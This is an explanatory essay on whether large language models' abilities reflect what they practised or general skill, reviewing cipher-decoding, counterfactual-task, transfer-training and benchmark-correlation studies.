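The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 decoded some rare shift ciphers well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did best around the familiar shift of 13. Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on every shift, so its results couldn't show whether common shifts were easier for it.

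### Why probability affects tasks with one right answer

Decoding a shift cipher is deterministic: the message and the shift together fix the answer. How common the decoded sentence is in English should therefore make no difference. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it might make a difference to a language model anyway. The rule says that

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

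The last term is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. The term before it is how likely the input would be if that answer were correct. For a shift cipher, this probability should be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other sentence. A wrong sentence should therefore be rejected however common it is, because the product of the two terms is 0.

But a neural network rarely learns probabilities of exactly zero. One of the test sentences ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that the model judges the coded letters to fit "owl" 100 times as well as "own". The model would then favour "own" by 10 to 1. If more practice with the cipher taught it that the letters fit "owl" 10,000 times as well, it would favour "owl" by 10 to 1. (McCoy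 and colleagues don't claim that models actually carry out this calculation, only that they should behave roughly as if they did.)

To test this, they took a set of ordinary sentences, swapped some words for unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 also counted a list of letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

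Bayes' rule also predicts what kind of mistakes a model will make. If it has hardly learned a cipher, it can infer almost nothing from the input, so its answer should be a very common piece of text. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a sentence about a professor from a shift-10 cipher, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This supports their explanation more strongly than low accuracy does, since many theories predict that a model will do badly on a rare cipher but few predict that its wrong answers will be common text.

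The effect of the input was weaker, as predicted. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it scored 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on unlikely ones. In three other tasks, the likelihood of the input had no statistically significant effect on its score. The input had a large effect when GPT-4 had to give the birthdays of public figures. It scored 99% for the people whom web text mentions most and 23% for those it mentions least. But nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so this result only shows that the model hadn't learned some of the birthdays.

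Comparing encoding with decoding is also an unusually clean test, because with a shift of 13 they are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forwards or backwards leads to the same letter. The rule therefore can't explain why GPT-4 scored 51% when the correct output was an ordinary English sentence but only 21% when it was a string of coded letters.

These results show that practice and the statistics of text affect what a model can do, even on tasks with exact answers. They don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks, and that any system that models text would probably favour likely text. The models could also still have a good deal of general ability in other areas, because the tests covered only places where the researchers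 expected weakness.

### What changed with reasoning models

GPT-4 mostly had to answer these questions without writing out its working. OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem at length before answering. If the earlier failures came from next-token prediction, adding a different kind of training might remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1.

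With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. It scored 99.9% on acronyms made from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, and 100% on acronyms made from first letters. Because near-perfect scores can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded unlikely sentences better when the letters were shifted by 13 than when they were shifted by 12.

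They also counted the tokens o1 produced on each problem. It used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same, and more for the rare cipher than for the common one. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions.

The likelihood of the answer still clearly affected o1's accuracy. On the shift cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. o1 was much better than GPT-4 overall, but it did worse on the same kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour likely text when it writes its reasoning, when it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both.

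The success of o1 on rare tasks may well be evidence of transfer, since its reinforcement learning seems unlikely to have included much practice at second-letter acronyms. Writing out the steps may also turn a rare task into several common ones. Picking the second letter of "leaping" is easy, and so is joining seven letters together, even if few people ever do both in a row. If so, the model already had the component skills, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them. That would be a limited but very useful kind of general ability. However, OpenAI hasn't published o1's training problems, so the model may have practised similar puzzles.

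*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested 18 models on 2,358 messages encoded with nine ciphers. The models saw three example messages with their coded forms and had to work out the rule themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with 45%, followed by o1 with 41%. But on a cipher modelled on a puzzle that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1 at its release, o1 scored 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5%. Practice on such puzzles would explain this gap, but training in reasoning may explain part of it too, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came second on that cipher with 24%.

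Li and colleagues also found that models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from context, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When they added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages to make guessing harder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' findings about likely answers.

But how hard a task is for a model evidently depends on more than how often it appears in text. In *CipherBank*, o1 scored 60% on a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and 79% on Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on, though Atbash is presumably less common online. One possible reason is that if a model has to identify the rule, it must choose between 25 shifts, while Atbash has only one version.

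More recent work still uses the shift cipher to study rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that generates general instructions for a task and adds them to the model's prompt. It cites earlier findings that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse with others. The new instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the earlier failures came from a missing step that a sentence of advice could supply. However, with a shift of 10, Llama improved noticeably and GPT-4o got worse.

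The models in these studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to what current systems can do. The effect of likely answers is most worth retesting, since it was still large in o1 after the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. McCoy and colleagues mention the option of letting a model run code, which could avoid both effects on these tasks because a short program decodes "owl" as reliably as "own". But writing that program is a very common task in training text, so success at it would be little evidence of how well the model handles rare tasks.

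### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Another kind of test takes a task that models do well and changes one of its assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the changed versions counterfactual. One example is arithmetic in base 9, which has no digit 9 and where columns carry at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 38, we start with 5 + 8, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 84, instead of the 83 of ordinary arithmetic.

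The method of adding columns and carrying is the same in both cases, so a model that has learned it should need only a small adjustment. A model that has mostly learned the results of ordinary sums will tend to answer 83. Another test uses Python, a programming language that numbers the items in a list from 0. The model has to work out what a program would do if Python counted from 1 instead.

Models might fail such questions because they don't understand the changed rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* therefore includes a comprehension check, a simpler question about the new rule. For base 9, the question might be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. Asking models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

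In most cases, though, the models did better than chance on the changed tasks. This partial success is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the training-target account, under which they should have had almost nothing to apply outside the familiar version. It is equally hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 had learned arithmetic as a general method. Partial transfer is the most natural reading, and McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of their finding about common and rare tasks.

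In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes to school mathematics problems. They turned questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of word problems, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Contamination may partly explain this, since a model that had seen the original question would have an advantage on it.

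They also added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Suppose Amina picks 30 apples on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are small. She has 50 apples, but a model may subtract the small ones and answer 45. Adding one such sentence reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so using them all is a reasonable habit to learn from such exercises, but here it gives the wrong answer. As with the cipher results, these scores apply only to models of that time. The method remains useful because anyone can generate new questions from a template and give them to a new model.

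### Whether people do the same

The main objection to all this evidence is that people also reason worse about unfamiliar things. Many people accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The mistake is obvious when "cats" replaces "roses". Psychologists call this a content effect. Ku and colleagues describe it as a classic finding about human reasoning and note that language models show the same bias.

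In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers. Most get it wrong, but when a rule with the same logic is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, most get it right. People have some general ability despite this difference, so doing better on familiar versions of a problem than on unfamiliar ones doesn't show that a mind has none.

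McCoy and colleagues rely partly on a contrast with people. They say that if someone decoded one message with a shift of 13, we might assume that this person knew the method and could decode any other shift equally well. They didn't measure this, though it is plausible for someone with a pencil and plenty of time. People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and they remember ordinary sentences better than shuffled words. A tired person decoding "a bridge of their owl" might also write "own".

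The size of the difference may still matter. It would be very surprising if a person who understood one shift fell from 82% to 2% on a neighbouring one. But a fair comparison needs matching conditions. GPT-4 answered without writing out any steps, so it should be compared with someone who decodes the whole sentence in their head, which most people would find extremely hard with any shift. A person with paper is a better match for o1.

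A useful experiment would compare models with people who had practised a shift of 13 but never used a shift of 12. Both groups would get the same instructions and sentences, and a comparable chance to write out their working. The researchers would adjust the difficulty until both scored about 80% on the familiar shift, because differences are hard to see when scores are near 0% or 100%. If people then scored 75% on the unfamiliar shift and a model scored 10%, the model's skill would be much more closely tied to what it had practised than the people's skill. If both fell to 40%, the familiarity effect would be no reason to think the model is less general than people.

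The experiment should also measure how quickly each group improves. Someone new to base 9 may do badly on the first few sums because the habit of carrying at ten is hard to suppress, and then do well after twenty. A model could receive the same twenty sums, with their answers, in its prompt. If it caught up as quickly as the person, its early mistakes would look like a similar habit. If it needed thousands of examples and further training, that would be much stronger evidence for the training-target account than a low score on the first attempt.

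## Experiments that train on one task and test on others

Researchers can also train a model on one task and measure how its scores on others change. This gives the most direct evidence about transfer, because the researchers control the training. If developers may have trained some models on a task without disclosing it, researchers can also correct for this by training all the models on that task so much that the earlier difference stops mattering.

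Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 pretrained models. Training on the test task means practising the kind of task a benchmark uses, without seeing the benchmark's own questions. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

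They used two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues turned into templates. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They then fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, and r is the score from guessing. c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older models with the same computation.

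Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the lead was 0.5 points on both, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

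The newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from being better at answering multiple-choice questions. Two other benchmarks, on school science and everyday situations, normally compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models scored about the same this way. When the models instead had to pick from lettered options, the newer ones led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to 0.8 points. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so contamination is an unlikely explanation.

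These results support the training-target account of why one model beats another on a benchmark, but they also give some evidence for the general-ability account. After equal practice, pretraining compute predicted scores very closely, even though the models had learned from different text. Scores for the Pythia models, which had been no better than chance on either benchmark, rose to the same trend as those of the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. The multiple-choice practice contained only about 30 million tokens from other tests, so it can't have taught Pythia most of the knowledge that MMLU covers. Pythia had presumably learned much of it in pretraining but couldn't use it to answer multiple-choice questions until after the practice.

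Low scores can be as misleading as high ones. Without extra practice, older models needed about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining before they began to beat guessing on MMLU. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they needed around one-twentieth as many. The ability had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, but it was already present in much smaller ones that had lacked practice at the test.

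### Training on mathematics alone

Giving models equal practice for a test shows how much of a lead comes from familiarity with that test. To measure transfer, researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They audited over 20 existing models, then trained their own.

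They sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). To compare gains, they defined a transferability index. The relative gain on a benchmark is (new score − old score) / old score. The index for a group is

100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

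If mathematics scores double and scores in another group rise by 20% on average, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

In the audit, all nine models that had learned by imitating worked solutions had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six models that had learned by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups had different starting points. Every reinforcement-learning model began as a plain pretrained model, whereas seven of the nine imitation models began as assistants that had already learned to follow instructions and so had more ability to lose. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80% and the pretrained version 47%. OpenThinker2-7B, which began from the assistant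 version, fell to 48%, the same score that SimpleRL-7B rose to from the pretrained version.

Huan and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment by starting both kinds of training from the same pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. The supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, including the long "thinking" text before each answer.

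| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation of thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA | Medical examinations | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
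| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation on mathematics produced similar gains in mathematics but had opposite effects on programming. Reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11 points, which wouldn't be expected if training improved only the tasks it targets. Imitation lowered the score by 8 points. So how training on one task affects others depends on the training method as well as the task.

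Huan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning disturbing the model less. It makes some of the model's own attempts more likely, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording at every token. On mathematics questions, a standard measure of the shift in next-token probabilities was 0.08 after reinforcement learning and 0.37 after a second version of the imitation training, which used solutions without thinking text. The explanation is plausible, but imitation also used a learning rate fifty times higher. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, so imitation with a lower rate might have done less damage.

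### How much of the gain is answer format

Some of the summary figures in this experiment are unreliable. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning tasks, but its four scores average 51.0. Its lead over the imitation model is therefore about 6 points instead of 15. They also report transferability indices for these tasks of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but applying their formula to their scores gives about 84 and 86, which puts imitation ahead.

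The indices are high mainly because of ACPBench, the planning test. After reinforcement learning, the model's ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 37% on LiveCodeBench. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about 0 for imitation.

The large rise on ACPBench probably doesn't come from better planning. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and the original model's score of 10.7% is worse than guessing would achieve even with nine options. The model was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. All three kinds of training, including imitation without thinking text, raised the score to between 65% and 69%, most likely because they all taught the model to finish with a clear answer. CoQA has a similar effect on the index for tasks that need little reasoning.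 Without it, the index for reinforcement learning falls from 29 to about 5.

Format also explains some of the losses. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B can answer with or without thinking text, using the same parameters. It scored 90.5% on IFEval without thinking text and 42.9% with it. The imitation model fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, close to the second figure, so its drop doesn't necessarily mean that it lost the ability to follow instructions. One prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The imitation model began with thinking text about the task instead, and went on for more than 3,000 repetitive tokens. However, imitation without thinking text also lowered the IFEval score, to 41.4%, so thinking text can't be the whole explanation.

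The most convincing gains from reinforcement learning are in programming and science, though a clearer answer format may have contributed to them. The gain on medical questions was only 2.6 points. Transfer appears to be partial and strongest in subjects close to mathematics, but one model and a few tests aren't enough to establish the pattern.

### Varying the problems and the reward separately

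Training on mathematics usually combines mathematics problems with an automatic check of the answer, so a gain in programming could come from the problems or from the check. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement-learning method and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended requests of the kind people send to a chatbot. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, which is not given the correct answer.

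| Training | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) | AlpacaEval 2, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The gains in mathematics barely depended on the training prompts or the reward. A model trained on chat, with no correct answers to learn from, improved on MATH500 almost as much as one trained on mathematics with its answers checked. Checking answers helped slightly more on the hardest competition problems, where the mathematics-trained model scored 14.3% and the chat-trained model scored 11.7%. Both kinds of training improved programming by similar amounts.

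In conversation, however, practising chat with a reward model was far more effective than practising mathematics with either reward. This was measured with AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a language model judge prefers a model's response to a reference response. With a different judge, the win rates were much lower (8.9% after mathematics with an answer check and 21.9% after chat), but the order was the same. Chat practice gave nearly all of the available gain in mathematics, while mathematics practice gave only about half of the available gain in conversation (45% with an answer check and 53% with the reward model).

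Better formatting accounts for only a small part of the gain on MATH500. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. After mathematics training with an answer check, reasoning errors fell by 7.0 points and format errors by 1.2. The programming gains are less certain. A second experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model from the same family. Before training, it scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the smaller model. After training, the larger model scored between 85% and 90%. It is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming than the smaller model, so its starting score probably reflects how it presented its answers.

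The chat result may not be evidence of very high transfer from conversation to mathematics. If such different kinds of practice all have the same effect, they may be removing an obstacle that affects many tasks rather than teaching mathematics. The obstacle could be a tendency to stop too soon or to continue the prompt instead of solving the problem. The reward model may also give higher scores to correct reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest, and some of the open-ended requests could involve mathematics or code, since they cover many subjects.

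The experiment also gives a small test of the middle position, which predicts that more varied training will transfer better for the same amount of practice. The results support this weakly at best. When training used an answer check, the model trained on questions from many subjects scored 84.2% on HumanEval and 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.9% and 29.9% for the model trained on mathematics alone. But on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, it scored 38.9%, while the mathematics-trained model and the untrained model both scored 43.4%. Five thousand questions may be too few for variety to have much effect, especially when most are about science and technology.

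### When practice helps some tasks and harms others

Program-generated puzzles make it easier to keep training tasks separate from test tasks. For *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 puzzle generators, each with an automatic answer checker. They trained a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of puzzle and tested it on others.

Scores improved in 13 of the 16 reported combinations of training and test tasks and fell slightly in the other three. Training on algorithmic puzzles, which require following procedures step by step, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised the score on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9%. But training on algebra lowered the score on Chollet's ARC puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%, and training on games lowered it to 4.3%. The skills from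 algebra and games evidently didn't carry over to ARC, which depends on recognising visual patterns that the model had to read as text.

The result for games suggests that the model sometimes learned something other than the skill it was practising. Its reward on games stopped improving early, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8 points. The game puzzles may have taught it to work through constraints, as Stojanovski and colleagues suggest. They may also have taught it to give its answers in the expected form. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which partly explains why it rose sharply at the start. Better formatting could also raise the test scores, even though they count only correct answers, because the scoring program has to find an answer before it can check it.

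Gains on established benchmarks were smaller. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, the Qwen model improved by 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, but a Llama model of the same size improved by only 1.1. On GSM8K both improved by 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The Qwen model's MATH result alone would give a much more favourable impression of transfer.

Training on mathematics can also make a model worse at programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one only pretrained and one already trained as an assistant, on ordinary mathematics problems, Countdown, or both. Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The average programming score fell in all six experiments. The largest fall, from 67.5% to 29.6%, came when the pretrained model was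 trained on Countdown.

These averages combine tests with differing results. Training the pretrained model on ordinary mathematics problems raised its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on MBPP, another programming test, from 64.8% to 39.2%. If mathematics had damaged the model's general programming ability, both scores should have fallen. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised both scores, with MBPP rising from 44.1% to 61.1%. Part of the difference may be that Li and colleagues included three worked examples with each MBPP question. These would have shown their model the expected format even before training, leaving less to gain from learning it.

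Code practice lowered the pretrained model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the assistant's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues found that the pretrained model had begun to format its answers inconsistently outside programming, which made them harder to extract. They also found that scores could fall severely if the template around a question differed between training and testing. A person who can solve an equation can usually still solve it when the exam paper is laid out differently, so this sensitivity counts against a very general ability. It also makes it harder to tell from a score what ability a model has lost.

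Transfer can be poor even within mathematics. Training on ordinary mathematics problems raised the pretrained model's MATH500 score by 19.6 points but lowered its Countdown score from 1.05% to 0.04%. The model often broke the rule that it must use every number exactly once. When trained on Countdown itself, it scored 76.6%. The assistant version was already better at following instructions, and training on ordinary problems raised its Countdown score from 24.4% to 35.3%. Following the rules seems to have been a separate skill that the pretrained model needed before its mathematical ability could help with Countdown.

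Practising both kinds of mathematics partly protected the pretrained model's programming ability. Its programming average was 64.2% after mixed practice, compared with 60.6% after ordinary mathematics alone and 29.6% after Countdown alone. This fits the middle position better than Yin and colleagues' results do. But the assistant version scored 67.4% after mixed practice, between its other two results, so variety didn't reliably help there.

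### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or draws it out

In several of these experiments, the model may already have had the ability being tested. This is a possible explanation when training on chat improves mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, or when training on a few thousand questions raises near-zero scores to respectable ones. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning ability or makes a model use abilities from pretraining more reliably.

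Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

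A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 2% of the problems with one attempt at each and about 87% with 100. Training then raises the chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model solves 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 100. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

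A model that gets the correct answer in one of many attempts may have guessed it, though. Answers to the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,000 attempts on about 63% of the problems. Language models guess better than that, because they can rule out many answers. A fairer comparison would check the working as well as the final answer, at least for problems the pretrained model rarely solves.

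Yin and colleagues' results partly conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding. On 90 AIME problems, three of the models Yin and colleagues trained did better than the original at every number of attempts up to 32. If training had only concentrated a model's attempts on problems it could already solve, its advantage should have shrunk with more attempts and eventually reversed. But 32 attempts may be too few for the reversal to appear. In the calculation above, the trained model would still solve 50% of the problems at 32 attempts, compared with 48% for the pretrained model.

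Other evidence suggests that much of the gain comes from abilities already in the model. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, Yin and colleagues' model reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, which accounted for most of its gain in mathematics and all of its gain in programming. By contrast, its win rate in conversation kept rising, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000. A model would probably need more than 1,000 prompts without reference answers to learn mathematics and programming from scratch.

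In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with standard RLVR. They then trained a second copy of the pretrained model to match the first model's next-token probabilities while changing only a very small set of numbers. The copy kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy, although its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. An update that short can't contain much new mathematical knowledge, so the copy must have relied mostly on what the pretrained parameters already held.

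Zhu and colleagues compressed the update to prove how well a model would do on new problems. When a model generates many answers per problem, their guarantee is roughly its average training accuracy minus

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here C is the length of the compressed update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 problems and δ = 0.05, an update of 100 bits reduces the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points. An update of a million bits would reduce it by more than 100 points, which makes the guarantee useless. Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees above the pretrained model's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

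In these cases, the guarantee rules out that RLVR only memorises its training problems, but it applies only to new problems from the same source. A guarantee for a different kind of task requires a separate sample of that task with known answers. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model trained on mathematics to be good at programming, which still has to be tested.

A short update can also produce what deserves to be called a new ability. A rule such as "check each step before continuing" is only a few words long, but it could let a model solve problems it would almost never have solved before. Similarly, o1 may have succeeded at rare tasks because training taught it to combine skills it already had. Whether this counts as creating an ability or drawing one out is partly a matter of definition. For transfer, it matters more whether the combination also works on problems that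 training didn't cover.

If most of the ability comes from pretraining, a defender of the training-target account can't explain a model's strengths only by the problems it practised in reinforcement learning. Nor is every gain on an unpractised task a newly learned general skill, as a defender of general ability might claim, because practice may have exposed knowledge of that particular task that the model already had from pretraining. Qwen models were pretrained on large amounts of text, presumably including a great deal of code and mathematics. Their improvement in programming after mathematics practice is transfer from the added practice, but programming wasn't new to them.

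### How far the results apply

The controlled transfer experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and most of the models came from the Qwen family. The models' developers had already chosen the pretraining text, perhaps with these benchmarks in mind. The Llama model's weak result in *Reasoning Gym* suggests that Qwen may not be typical, although Yin and colleagues report that their main pattern also held for a Llama model. These experiments can't show whether larger models would transfer more because they have more knowledge to draw on, or gain less because they already use that knowledge well.

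The tests were also similar to the training. Working carefully through written steps helps with mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and nearly all of these problems have answers that a program can check. Conversation is less similar, and mathematics practice gave only about half of the possible gain in it. None of the experiments tested whether practice on text improves physical skills, or whether it helps a model notice that a car has to be at the car wash. They also didn't measure how quickly a trained model learns a new subject, which is what Sutskever's comparison of two students is about.

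A stronger experiment would remove one subject, such as programming, from the pretraining text. Researchers would train several models on otherwise similar collections, then compare how much practice each model needed to learn the missing subject. This would separate transfer from the recovery of knowledge the model already had. It would also be much more expensive than fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand problems, and removing every trace of programming from internet text would be difficult.

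## Correlations among benchmark scores and what a general factor means

Training experiments on small models don't settle how far abilities transfer between tasks in the largest models, which outsiders can't retrain. Researchers can still compare the finished models' scores on many tests. These scores are strongly correlated, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science too. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people over a century ago and summarised it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among test scores. The general factor in language models is usually stronger than the one in people. A strong factor can arise without any transfer between tasks, however, so it doesn't prove that models have general ability.

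### How to compute the factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so five tests have a total variance of 5.

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the five tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is called the first eigenvalue. If the tests were unrelated, the first eigenvalue would be 1, or 20% of the total variance. If every model had the same relative position on all five tests, it would be 5, or 100%.

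Krakauer ran a principal component analysis on 19 models' published scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5, so the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r, so 4.50 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.875. The weights were all between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's score on this component is practically its average standardised result. On a scale from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 100 for o1-preview, GPT-4 scored 58.

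Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

Both methods use only the differences between models. If no model could track a hidden object, all models would get the same score on a tracking test, and that test couldn't correlate with any other. A factor can therefore account for 90% of the variance even if every model lacks a particular skill.

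### What a general factor means in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single general intelligence, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. In human samples, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Scores on it help predict people's education, job performance and health. (Researchers have reported general factors in other animals too, including dogs and orangutans.)

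Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general intelligence. If the mind had 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 abilities, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance.

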